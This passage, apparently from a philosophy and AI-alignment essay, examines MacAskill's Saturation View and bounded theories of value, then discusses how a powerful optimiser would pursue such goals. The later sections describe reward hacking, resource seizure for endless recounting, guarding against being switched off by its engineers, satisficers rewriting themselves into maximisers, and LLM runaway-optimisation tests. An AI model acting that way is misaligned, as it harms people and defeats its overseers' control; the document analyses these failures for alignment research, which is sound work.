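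MacAskill illustrates this with a three-by-three grid and the function φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so each of the nine cells can contribute at most 1. Experiences that are barely good or barely bad belong to the central cell, and their welfare counts only there. Stronger experiences belong to the other eight cells, and the welfare of each is divided equally between its own cell and all neighbouring cells, including the centre and any diagonal neighbours. The welfare of an experience in a corner is therefore spread across four cells, and that of one in the middle of a side across six.

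Suppose two good experiences in a corner have a total welfare of 8 and add 2 to the intensity of each of four cells. A good experience with a welfare of 6 in the middle of an adjoining side adds 1 to each of six cells, including the same four. Four cells now have an intensity of 3 and a brightness of 3/4, and two have an intensity of 1 and a brightness of 1/2, so the total brightness is 4. A bad experience with a welfare of −4 in another corner darkens four cells by 1/2 each. The value of this world is 4 − 2 = 2.

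A monoculture can light at most six cells, so its value stays below 6, while a varied world can light all nine and approach 9. The next table compares putting all the welfare in one cell, in the middle of a side, with dividing the same total equally among all eight kinds of strong experience.

| Total welfare | All of one kind | Divided among eight kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
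| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| 60,000 | 5.999 | 8.998 |

In a nearly empty world, variety hardly matters. Once one region is bright, more welfare of the same kind adds very little value. A monoculture with a thousand times as much welfare is still worse than the varied world with 60 units.

This happens sooner in the grid than it would in a realistic landscape. MacAskill thinks such a landscape would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, with each experience lighting only a tiny part of it. He also favours a function that stays almost linear until there are enormous numbers of near-copies. One example is φ(x) = x/(1 + x^10)^(1/10), which at half its maximum differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000. A second identical life would then be worth almost as much as the first.

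That separates the theory from an older idea that two people with exactly the same experiences are one person. On the older idea, a perfect copy of someone adds nothing, but a copy who sees a background object in a different shade counts in full. In his replies to readers, published after the draft, MacAskill says he tried to base the Saturation View on this idea. He gave up because the best future would then be a huge number of almost identical lives, and he wanted more variety than that.

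### The assumptions behind the results

Forethought illustrates how the Saturation View avoids the Repugnant Conclusion with a world of 10^49 people of each of the eight strong kinds, all at welfare 10. The value of this world is already very close to 9. Forethought then applies the first step of the Mere Addition Paradox, which makes everybody slightly better off and adds 10^100 people at welfare 0.001. This improves the world because it brightens the central cell.

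The next step would level everyone to barely positive welfare. But then all the experiences would be in the central cell, and the world's value would fall below 1. Under this theory, levelling is an improvement only if people keep the same kinds of experience, and people with barely good experiences can't have all the kinds that the first population had. The argument fails at this step because it assumes that only welfare levels matter.

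The concave function alone is not enough for this. If barely good experiences came in as many kinds as wonderful ones and lit as much of the landscape, a vast number of them could light every cell. MacAskill must also assume that barely good experiences, however many and varied, can never achieve as much as better ones can. He calls this assumption low-welfare confinement.

He defends it in two ways. First, he says the landscape is only a device for stating which kinds of variety are worth having, so we may shape it to fit our considered judgements, including our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion. That is a legitimate way to build a theory, but a theory built this way isn't independent evidence that the conclusion is false. Second, he says some experiences, such as a flash of creative insight or a sense of the sublime, can't be only barely good, though a bike ride can be almost neutral.

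This second defence works better if the theory adds up experiences rather than whole lives. A life with great joy and terrible suffering can be barely worth living overall and still contain every kind of wonderful experience. If the theory adds up experiences, an enormous population of these "rollercoaster" lives could be better than a smaller population of excellent ones, which MacAskill does not find repugnant. If the theory added up whole lives, it could favour helping a person with a very unusual life over a worse-off person whose life resembled many others, even when the first person would gain less.

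Fanaticism fails for the simpler reason that no prize can be worth more than V_max, the value of the best possible world, so a chance p of any prize is worth at most p × V_max. In the nine-cell example, a guaranteed world with a value of 8.85 is better than any gamble between a larger prize and nothing, unless the chance of winning is above 98%. This holds only if there is a ceiling on the value of the whole landscape as well as on each region. If there were infinitely many regions and all counted equally, a civilisation could keep adding value without limit by finding new kinds of experience. MacAskill therefore assumes either that the landscape is finite or that the value available in its regions shrinks fast enough to have a finite sum.

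The theory also implies a point at which to stop accepting the devil's swaps, each of which offers ten times as much welfare at 0.999 times the probability. The early swaps are worth making because the extra welfare can include new kinds of experience. Later swaps can only add near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance, which isn't worth even a slight extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas would still call the theory timid, but it explains why the extra welfare becomes worth so little. Bounded total utilitarianism implies a similar stopping point without that explanation.

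### Egyptians, aliens and other people we cannot affect

If extra welfare matters less when there is already a lot of it, its value depends on how much there is. A theory with this feature gives up separability, so the happiness of the ancient Egyptians can be relevant to whether a couple should have a child. Jeff McMahan raised this kind of objection in 1981, and the Egyptian example is Parfit's.

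Some failures of separability are less absurd than this. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, give the example of someone who cares about inequality within a community. For that person, whether adding someone much poorer is an improvement can depend on how well the neighbours are doing. People may disagree with this view, but the neighbours, unlike the ancient Egyptians, are at least connected to the new person.

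Kalle Grill tried to keep the Egyptians' welfare from affecting our choices by averaging welfare only among people born at about the same time and then adding up the averages. Tarsney and colleagues reply that a woman in ancient Mesoamerica had no more reason than we do to consider the Egyptians, although some of them were her contemporaries. Grill's view can also rate a change as an improvement when it harms everyone. Suppose two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in one period and a third, with welfare 11, in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the later period and everyone's welfare is 1 lower, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

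MacAskill answers the Egyptian objection by saying that, on the Saturation View, unaffected people matter only if their experiences are similar to ours. If two populations have experiences in separate parts of the landscape, their combined value is exactly the sum of their separate values. This almost never holds on Ng's view. Forethought also suggests that if somebody had already created trillions of perfect replicas of ancient Egyptian society, it would seem quite natural to count that against creating another.

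This makes the problem smaller in ordinary cases, but the theory was designed for extraordinary ones. Someone who rejects the total view because of what it implies about 10^100 people can't easily dismiss an objection for involving trillions of distant copies. The value of creating a deeply happy person could then depend on the inner lives of aliens too far away for anyone ever to learn about.

An infinite universe makes this worse. A commenter on MacAskill's replies to readers points out that if space is infinite and sufficiently varied, every possible kind of experience probably occurs infinitely often. Each kind would then already contribute as much value as it can, and nothing anyone did could add more. Under the Saturation View, such a universe has finite value, and adding a new kind of experience to an infinite monoculture is an improvement. But when saving a life adds no new kind of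 experience, MacAskill has to use hyperreal numbers to count it as an improvement, and the improvement is infinitesimal. These infinitesimal differences only break ties, so they avoid most of the problems that hyperreals cause for the total view.

### When a ceiling makes no practical difference

In a large universe, a bounded theory can also imply almost the same choices as an unbounded one, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. With V = x/(x + 10^11) and no other people in the universe, the first 100 trillion lives bring 99.90% of the maximum and the next 100 trillion add 0.05 percentage points. If there are already 10^20 units of welfare elsewhere, the first 100 trillion lives add very little, and the second 100 trillion add 99.9998% as much as the first. A planner with this goal would again risk 100 trillion people for a slightly better than even chance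 of doubling their number.

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Teruji Thomas prove similar results for other theories. For any two populations, adding the same large enough background population to both makes the average view and variable-value views agree with a critical-level view whenever it says that one of the two is better. The critical level is the average welfare of the background. They also calculate how large the background has to be for the average view, but they can give no general figure for variable-value views, because g may stay nearly straight over an arbitrarily long range.

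They then estimate the real background population. If 10^11 mammals were alive at any given time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and a tenth of them were replaced each year, about 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10^20. Most were small animals with short lives, so their average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. Someone with a variable-value view would then act much like a supporter of the total view. If advanced alien civilisations make up most of the background population, the average could be almost anything.

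One reply is that a mouse should count for less than a person. Tarsney and Thomas try weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, treating every non-human mammal as a mouse. That still leaves the equivalent of about 23 trillion people, thousands of times the present human population.

Another reply is to ignore everyone outside our causal future. This gives up the simple idea that we should make the world as a whole better, and it can set people with identical values against each other. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, Ann and Ben each want the highest average welfare among people in their own causal future. Ann acts first. She can create someone with welfare 0 who will die before Ben chooses, or someone with welfare −1 who will live afterwards. Ben can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6.

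If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that person and chooses the one at 6, so the average in Ann's future is 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben chooses the three at 5, because this gives an average of 3.5, while choosing the one at 6 would give 2.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which has an average of 3.75 in Ann's future and 5 in Ben's.

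### Limits on how bad things can get

So far the examples have mostly been about good lives, for which a ceiling has some intuitive appeal. A common-sense utopia ten times as large does not seem ten times as good. *Beyond Existential Risk* asks us to imagine the opposite, a future in which all the resources of the Solar System support beings in excruciating pain. Making it ten times as large does seem roughly ten times as bad. If so, someone facing this future should accept a gamble between painless extinction and the tenfold version only if the chance of extinction is above 90%. (The paper states the condition as a chance of extinction below 10%, apparently by mistake.)

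But a theory that puts a ceiling on good without a floor on bad has the alarming implication that promoting extinction might be one of the best things to do. There are about 10^22 star systems within reach. If common-sense utopia around one star is already close to the ceiling, no future can be much better than that, while the worst future could be about 10^22 times as bad as a hell around one star. Survival then has negative expected value if the chance of that worst future is above roughly one in 10^22, and nobody can be confident that the chance is so small.

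A defender could put the ceiling much higher, so that a good future can also grow for a long time before its value levels off. The required chance of disaster would then be larger, but the defender would have to give up the claim that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be. A defender could also appeal to side-constraints that forbid killing people whatever the expected value. These would rule out the most horrifying way of acting on the ranking but would not change the ranking.

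The lack of a floor also brings back fanaticism about preventing suffering. Forethought gives an example with two options. The first is a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering. The second is a billion billion galaxies of bliss, with a tiny risk that a sufficiently huge number of people with very slightly bad lives will also exist. This risk can be as small as one in Graham's number, an integer far too large to write out in ordinary notation. If badness adds up without limit, the first option is better.

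MacAskill prefers to give bad experiences the same kind of limit as good ones, but then additional suffering can count for almost nothing. Suppose the intensity of bad experience in some region is already a million. With φ(x) = x/(x + 1), doubling it makes the world worse by only 0.0000005. A single mild pleasure of 0.001 in a region with no pleasure so far makes the world better by about 0.001, which is 2,000 times as much. The theory would therefore favour causing all that extra agony for the sake of the pleasure, even though the earlier suffering of others does not make the new victims' pain any milder.

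MacAskill calls his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. He replies that any theory with a floor has this problem once people maximise expected value. For example, there might be a 50% chance that the universe is otherwise empty and a 50% chance that it already contains vast suffering. An act would add one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If the existing suffering is close enough to the floor, the act raises expected value. He can make such cases rarer by putting the floor astronomically low and keeping the function nearly straight above it, but he can't remove them.

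If the floor is further from zero than the ceiling is, some possible amount of suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it. Some people will welcome that result. A supporter must still decide whether many kinds of torture are worse than one kind repeated, as a symmetrical theory implies. MacAskill has only a weak intuition that they are. In his replies to readers, he says a supporter could treat all bad experiences as one kind while still counting many kinds of good. This would remove any preference between varied and uniform hells, but additional suffering would still count for little.

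### Variety that benefits nobody

The nine-cell example makes Thornley's objection that no one benefits from variety harder to dismiss. In that example, a monoculture with 600 units of welfare has a value of 5.94, and a varied world with 60 units has a value of 7.71. If both worlds contain the same people, everyone could have a tenth of the welfare in the varied world, and it would still be better according to the theory.

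MacAskill answers with his comparison between a world and a single life. Someone who chooses variety over repeating her best moment makes some of her future moments less good than they could have been. She might complain at one of those moments, but MacAskill replies that she would be misunderstanding what makes her life as a whole good. Utilitarians often say that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance. If they are right, we could evaluate the world as if everyone were living one life, and the same answer would apply.

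A varied life belongs to someone who can remember it and be glad of how it went, but the world has no such owner. One can also ignore the boundaries between people by treating every moment as separate and adding up the welfare in each, which leads back to the total view. Broome calls this a disuniting approach. MacAskill needs the opposite, a uniting approach, and the choice between them is about as controversial as the preference for variety he wants to support.

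A reader called Vitalik worried that if a billion people live similar, moderately good lives, the theory might favour giving all the extra resources to one person so that the world contains a wealthy tycoon. MacAskill accepts that it could, but only if the tycoon's experiences differ in character. Being better off is not enough, because welfare is not part of an experience's kind. With variety held fixed, more inequality is never an improvement.

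People who do value variety could have a practical reason to coordinate. If everyone separately chooses the best life for themselves, they may all choose the same one. They might each prefer an agreement that different groups will live differently, much as people who would not build a park alone may agree to pay for one together.

### Whether a near-best future is easy to reach

If value has a ceiling, an excellent future seems easy to reach. If a common-sense utopia has most of the value possible, a civilisation need not use every galaxy or find the perfect form of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill test this idea in *No Easy Eutopia*. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and near-best if it has at least 90%. They ask how likely a mostly great future is if humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever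 is best.

If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, the background makes value nearly proportional to resources, and the target is as narrow as on the total view. To avoid this, a view must apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. Such a view can conflict with stochastic dominance, because a choice that gives better odds for the universe as a whole may give worse odds for humanity's contribution.

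Even then, the result depends on how the theory combines good and bad. Let one unit be the amount of good in a common-sense utopia around one star, or an equal amount of bad, and let f(x) = x/(x + 1), so that one utopia is halfway to the upper limit of 1. A theory can apply f to the good and the bad separately and then subtract the results, or it can subtract the bad from the good first and apply f to the difference.

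| Future | Good and bad separately | Good and bad together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units of good | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 10^22 of good, 1 of bad | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10^22 of good, 10 of bad | 0.09 | 1.00 |

If good and bad count separately, one terrible star system among 10^22 is enough to destroy half the value of an otherwise perfect future. To avoid such a loss, a civilisation would have to eliminate almost every serious wrong across the reachable universe. The standard is even stricter if the worst futures are worse than the best ones are good.

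Counting goods and bads together makes the target easy to hit, but tiny changes can then matter far too much. Suppose a million galaxies of flourishing exactly balance a million galaxies of misery, so that the future is as good as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would raise it to half of the maximum, though almost everything else stayed the same. Like any view that puts a low ceiling on good, this one also tends to favour extinction if it puts no limit on bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think that only a narrow and rather implausible group of theories makes a mostly great future easy to reach.

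The Saturation View is not in that group. In his replies to readers, MacAskill says that a future full of joyful and very different human lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because human-like experiences might be a small part of the range of possible experiences, and most of the rest might belong to minds unlike ours. A theory can allow people to stop making copies and still require them to explore almost every good way of being conscious.

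Someone who can't decide between these theories might average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person who gives equal weight to each of three theories: an unbounded one, on which common-sense utopia has almost none of the value of the best future, and two bounded ones, on which it has 80%. The average is about 53%, so she would give up common-sense utopia for a gamble between the best future and extinction only if the chance of the best future were higher than 53%. But this method treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every theory. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the unbounded theory's influence over ordinary choices by a factor of more than a billion, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd.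 They suggest that an undecided person should, if anything, give the unbounded theory more influence when comparing good futures.

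## What a powerful optimiser does with each kind of goal

Suppose engineers build a machine that can rearrange galaxies, and they can give it any one of the goals discussed so far. The machine understands the world extremely well, always picks the plan with the highest expected score on that goal, and has no other goal.

### The cheapest thing that counts

If the goal is to have as many people as possible, the machine needs a test for what counts as a person, and it will look for whatever passes with the fewest resources. On Newberry's figures, 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run 85 trillion minds at 20 watts each. If a stripped-down program passes the same test on one watt, the machine will build those programs instead, because the same sunlight could run 1,700 trillion of them. If the goal counts everyone who has ever lived, the machine will also shorten their lives. Running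 minds one after another for a second each would produce about 3.2 billion people in a century, a span that one human could have lived through.

The engineers can tighten the test by requiring memories, friendships and a lifespan of 80 years. Each requirement rules out one easy substitute, and the machine switches to the next easiest. Developers of language models face a milder form of this problem when they train a model to score well on a proxy for the quality they want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that with too much of this training, the score keeps rising while the real quality levels off and then gets worse. Updating the proxy with fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

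A machine that maximises welfare needs a measure of welfare, and the same thing can happen there. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells an exchange about Bill Hibbard's proposal to build a superintelligence that maximises human happiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that if the machine recognised happiness by counting smiles, it would score highest by filling the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard and others replied that nothing intelligent would mistake a smiley for a happy person. But the machine could know that the smileys feel nothing and still make them, because its score counts smiles. Even with a perfect measure of welfare, it would do whatever is best on the total view, which could well be a monoculture.

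An optimiser can also meet satiable goals in ways nobody intended. The surest way to prevent hunger is to ensure that nobody exists who could be hungry, and Smart made a similar objection to Popper. The engineers could instead ask for everyone alive today to live a long life and always have enough to eat. This goal is harder to cheat because the machine has to keep those particular people alive, but problems arise once they are fed.

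### A target it can never be sure of meeting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. The AI would not stop at a million. A rational agent is never completely certain of anything it learns through its senses, so there is always a tiny probability that it has miscounted. Making more paperclips lowers that probability, and extra paperclips do not violate the goal. If the goal is exactly a million, the AI makes no extras, but it can go on counting and inspecting the paperclips for ever. It can also keep building computers to check whether it has overlooked some way of being wrong.

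A target of 100 trillion people works the same way. Suppose the machine scores 1 if it meets the target and 0 otherwise, and that it has created the people and is 99.9% sure of the count. Suppose also that turning a galaxy into equipment for recounting and guarding them would make it 99.99% sure, and that each further galaxy would again cut its remaining doubt to a tenth.

| Galaxies used | Confidence that the target is met | Expected score added by the last galaxy |
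|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | – |
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 99.999% | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 0.000009 |

The first galaxy could have supported about 10^21 people at Bostrom's density of 10 billion per star. Since the goal gives no value to anyone beyond the target, the machine loses nothing by using the galaxy for counting instead. All the galaxies within reach can add at most 0.001 to the expected score, but the machine will still use every one that makes it slightly more certain of the count. A machine with the total view would take the same galaxies, but it would use them to produce welfare.

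Scoring the target differently does not remove the problem. Under a capped target, a shortfall of 1% lowers the score by only 0.01, so correcting a possible miscount is less urgent but still worth something. If the machine has built whatever needed the fewest resources to pass its test, its largest doubt may be whether it has built people at all. If it hasn't, it scores zero under every version of the target. The machine also has to guard a standing population for as long as the target applies, against epidemics, dying stars and anyone who might switch the machine off, including the engineers.

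A bounded value function that levels off also counts nothing against using a galaxy. The machine would refuse most doubling bets, but it would still take a free galaxy. If 100 trillion people already achieve nearly all the possible value, and the machine can use the galaxy to cut the chance of a total disaster from 0.1% to 0.01%, its expected value again rises by about 0.0009.

The ceiling does help when the galaxy has owners who might fight back. A gain of 0.0009 justifies at most about a 0.09% risk of losing everything, so the machine would leave alone any neighbours strong enough to pose a greater risk. The ceiling would not protect weaker neighbours.

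### Charging for resources

An obvious fix is to penalise the machine for whatever it uses. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, describes a program that slides numbered tiles into order. It scores 100 for an ordered grid, minus one for each step. Solving the puzzle in two steps scores 98, and any unnecessary move would lower the score. If the program could use a step to check its answer, it would do so only when the check raised its chance of success by more than one percentage point.

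In the same way, if the penalty is 0.001 for each galaxy used, the machine stops at 99.9% certainty, because the next galaxy would add only 0.0009. But if the penalty is proportional to the resources used, one star system in a galaxy of 100 billion systems carries a penalty of 10^−14, and the machine would dismantle ours for any greater gain in certainty. If the engineers raise the penalty to 0.001 for each star system, the 10,000 systems needed to house 100 trillion people at Bostrom's density carry a penalty of 10 points, and the machine gives up the target because it is worth only 1 point.

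The engineers therefore have to set a larger penalty for using inhabited planets, and anything else people value, which means specifying what matters after all. They also have to define "use". A machine penalised only for its own consumption could persuade people to do the recount for it, or build a second machine whose consumption did not count towards the penalty.

### Settling for good enough

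A satisficer whose standard is 99.9% could stop once the 100 trillion people exist. But as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, it could also accept a plan to turn itself into a maximiser or build one, since a maximiser would very probably meet the standard. If rewriting itself is easy, this might be the first acceptable plan it finds.

Armstrong later wrote that the real problem with a satisficer is that its behaviour is undefined. Its standard separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones but doesn't determine which acceptable plan it will choose. It would need an extra instruction to do the least that the task requires, as people imagine it doing, and someone would have to define "least". Bostrom made a related point in discussing paperclips, that the first adequate plan to occur to a superintelligence might be an enormous one.

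Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) specifies how the agent chooses. The engineers start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some process they already trust, such as human planning. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top plans whose base probabilities add up to a fraction q, and picks one of them at random, weighted by base probability. If q is 1%, this is like drawing at random from the best 1% of the plans the trusted process would produce.

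No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any harm, it follows that

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution.

Suppose one human plan in a billion would use a galaxy's resources for a recount. With q at one in a thousand, the quantilizer's chance of choosing such a plan is at most a thousand times higher, or one in a million. The same thousandfold limit applies to every kind of harm, including those nobody thought to list, which is a great advantage over penalising resource use.

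The protection weakens as the task becomes more ambitious. If only one human plan in a trillion would lead to 100 trillion people, a quantilizer with q at one in a thousand will succeed at most once in a billion attempts. To make success likely, the engineers have to lower q to about one in a trillion. The upper bound on the probability of a galaxy-sized recount is then one in a billion multiplied by a trillion, or 1,000, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

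Repeated choices also weaken a quantilizer's bound on risk. Suppose a disaster requires five harmless-looking steps, and a human would take each one independently one time in a thousand, so that all five happen once in 10^15 cases. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q at 1% can raise each probability to one in ten, which makes the disaster ten billion times as likely. Choosing the whole sequence at once would restore the original limit of a hundredfold increase, but the machine would have to plan everything in advance.

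Aspiration-based agents have no score to maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver, 2024) describes an agent that is given a range of acceptable totals for one or more quantities. The agent chooses actions that keep the expected totals within that range, and it updates its aspiration as events unfold. The engineers might ask for an expected population of 95 to 105 trillion, with at most one galaxy used.

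This removes the incentive for the recount. If the machine is 99.9% sure that there are 100 trillion people and otherwise expects none, the expected population is 99.9 trillion, which is already in range, so more certainty would not make the plan more acceptable. But a plan with an even chance of 200 trillion people or none has an expected population of 100 trillion, so it would be acceptable too. The engineers could rule it out by telling the machine to make the result as predictable as possible, but then the machine would again have a reason to seek more certainty. It would be better to set an acceptable range for unpredictability too.

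Many plans will usually meet all the ranges, so the machine still needs a way to choose among them. Heitzig and colleagues treat this freedom as room for further safety criteria. That seems the most promising of these repairs, though the guarantee depends on how accurate the machine's model of the world is and on somebody thinking of every quantity that needs a range.

### A goal both definable and desirable

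These repairs change how a machine pursues its goal, but Tegmark concluded that nobody has yet identified a final goal for the universe that appears both definable and desirable. Leaving quantum effects aside, a fully defined goal would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time. But there may be no end of time in physics, and an arrangement reached earlier would not usually last. A function that scores arrangements by "goodness" would need a value for each of more than a googolplex of possibilities. Most contain no stars, planets or people, so human preferences are little guide to how good they are.

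Tegmark also gave an example of a goal that stops making sense. Suppose engineers tell an AI to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then learns enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls. Maximising "meaning" or "welfare" might fail in the same way. Entropy is a possible goal that is easy to define, and closed physical systems already tend to maximise it, but without gravity they end up uniform and unchanging. Another possible goal is to maximise the universe's total computing capacity, which a machine could increase without keeping any people.

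A goal should be both definable and desirable, and most of the goals in this debate fail one of these tests. A count of human bodies might be definable but is not desirable by itself, while a sum of welfare is more desirable but much harder to define. Tegmark's standard is very demanding because it requires a goal to make sense for every possible future. He accepts that winning a chess game or driving legally to an address is well defined, since the time and setting are limited. This is a reason to give powerful machines limited tasks rather than a purpose for the universe.

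Peter Eckersley reached a similar conclusion from population ethics in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), which argued that the field's impossibility theorems are a practical problem for any system that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so it has to violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, all of which seem almost undeniable. A machine that maximises the function will act on its rankings even where a philosopher could notice the violation and reconsider.

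Eckersley's alternative is to make the machine uncertain about its objective. It could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or spread its confidence over several complete rankings. He proved that the impossibility theorems then set a minimum amount of uncertainty. In the Mere Addition Paradox, for example, no consistent ranking can accept all three claims that A+ is at least as good as A, that B is better than A+ and that B is not better than A. Each ranking therefore rejects at least one, so the machine must give at least one claim a probability of at least a third of being false.

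How much moral uncertainty helps depends on how the machine acts on it. If it scores each outcome under every theory and maximises the average score, that average is itself a utility function, and the machine will again seek ever more certainty that it has met its goal. A machine that leaves two outcomes unranked when the theories disagree about them is more promising. For example, using a galaxy's resources to recount the population is better on the population target and worse on the total view, so the machine could refer the decision to people. But if it referred every disputed choice, it would be asking constantly, because almost every large decision changes who will exist.

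### Doubts about the single-minded machine

Heylighen thinks the imagined machine has little to do with real AI. He argues that human values are too numerous and context-dependent to fit into one utility function, and that intelligence depends on them. A chess player who considered about 30 moves on each of 60 turns would face some 4 × 10^88 sequences, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An agent has to ignore nearly all of them, and Heylighen says it uses values to judge which ones are relevant. Language models absorb those values from human writing. A model asked to design a paperclip factory will not suggest humans as raw material, because almost nothing in its training text makes that a plausible continuation.

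A machine could take over a galaxy to guard 100 trillion people even if its plan fell far short of the best possible one, which nobody can compute. Similarly, chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

The claim about plausible continuations is harder to assess. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model which has to handle many different inputs may do better by searching for a good answer than by memorising one for each, and that such a search can arise even when developers train the model only to predict the next word. The goal of that search need not match the training goal, because the two only have to agree on the training examples. A program that has seen only white dogs and darker cats, for example, can succeed by treating everything white as a dog. This undermines Heylighen's confidence,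 but also the assumption that engineers can choose a population target and install it, since they might aim for 100 trillion people and get a machine that pursues something else.

Heylighen also grants much of the case against maximisers. He says a company that forced a model to serve one utility function would recreate the problem of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. He disagrees mainly about whether anyone will build such a system and whether it would be competent enough to be dangerous. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. A goal of this kind is close to a satiable goal.

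Menezes offers a different reason for doubt. If his tile-sliding program could rewrite its own scoring rule, it could give itself an infinite score however the tiles were arranged. He concludes that a designed superintelligence will eventually do this and become inert. He adds that engineers who protect the scoring rule make the machine more dangerous, because they extend the time during which it is powerful and still pursuing its goal.

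This argument depends on how the machine judges the change. If its goal is a high number from its scoring rule, rewriting the rule is ideal. If its goal is ordered tiles, it can foresee that the tiles will stay out of order after the change, so it has a reason to refuse. For the same reason, many writers expect an advanced AI to protect its goals. Tegmark is less sure, and points out that people deliberately defeat the purposes for which their desires evolved when they use contraceptives or drink diet soda. Even a machine whose only goal was a high score might not remain inactive, since it would have a reason to guard the computer that stored the score.

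### Tests with set points and diminishing returns

Researchers can test part of this by giving existing models goals that include a limit. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in simple simulations, running each test ten times for 100 steps. At every step, the model received a few numbers, replied with the amounts it would harvest or consume, and got a reward. Its instructions were to learn from the results and optimise for the best rewards.

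In one test, two models had to keep a single bodily measure near its target while random changes pushed it up or down, and both mostly succeeded. In another, they had to do the same for two independent measures. They often began well but then drove one measure far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini had raised the second measure to 309 units above its target of 100 by step 31. It then kept increasing its consumption, usually by five units at a time, until it was consuming 325 units in a single step at step 99. By then the measure was 10,984 units above its target, although the random changes never exceeded a few units.

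Another test had no set point, but each extra unit of a resource earned less than the one before. At each step, the models could collect ten units, split however they chose between two resources. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku had totals of 149 and 151 after seven steps. From step 11 it put all ten units into the first resource, and it finished with 1,076 and 154. If the reward for another unit was inversely proportional to the total already collected, a unit of the second resource was by then worth seven times as much as a unit of the first. Telling the models to balance the two improved their results, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with 125 and 1,105.

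The models also harvested potatoes that regrew faster when more remained in the ground. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too many and slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum and then harvested too little, often repeating the same short cycle of amounts. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta conclude in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that once a model goes wrong, it usually does not recover.

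These results are hard to interpret. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the failures by reading the logs and published selected runs without overall scores, so the examples do not show how common the failures were. Both models date from 2024, and far more capable systems have appeared since. The failures also differ from Bostrom's case. His AI keeps making paperclips because each one raises its expected score, whereas GPT-4o mini lowered its own reward by consuming more. One explanation that Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider is that the models were copying the pattern of their recent answers, which could produce both the repeated cycles and the runaway growth without any drive to maximise.

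Other experiments have found that models drift during long tasks. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business. Every model had some runs that went off course, often because it misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, so not every failure in a long task looks like maximising. Pihlakas and colleagues also cite Seungpil Lee and colleagues, who had models play slot machines and found that bankruptcies rose substantially when the models could choose their own targets and bet sizes, so a model may not stop at a limit it sets itself.

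Several agents with limited aims can also exhaust a shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language model agents drew on an energy reserve that could regenerate, deteriorate or run down. Each was told only to keep itself operating, and they could not communicate or make rules. The study treats the resulting overuse as a coordination failure that defeated the agents' own purpose. Even an agent that aims only to survive has a reason to take more now if it is unsure of its future supply.

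### Training AI systems to want less

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers encourage one-sided behaviour by combining different rewards linearly. If a system divides ten units between two aims and every unit adds one point, every division scores ten. If one aim counts even slightly more, the system scores highest by giving it all ten units. If the reward is instead the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, an equal division scores highest. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training language models with rewards that have diminishing returns like this, or that fall when a quantity goes beyond its proper range. In their own tests, the models only read such rewards as text during the task, so it is not yet known whether training would work better.

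A range with an upper limit gives the machine a reason not to overfeed people, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to leave a galaxy alone if it could use the galaxy to check that they are fed. To protect the galaxy, the engineers would have to include its undisturbed state among the things the machine keeps in range. Having several limited goals helps to the extent that those goals cover what the machine would otherwise use up.

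Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AI systems so that extra resources matter less and less to them, whatever their final goals turn out to be. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The ideal they recommend is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

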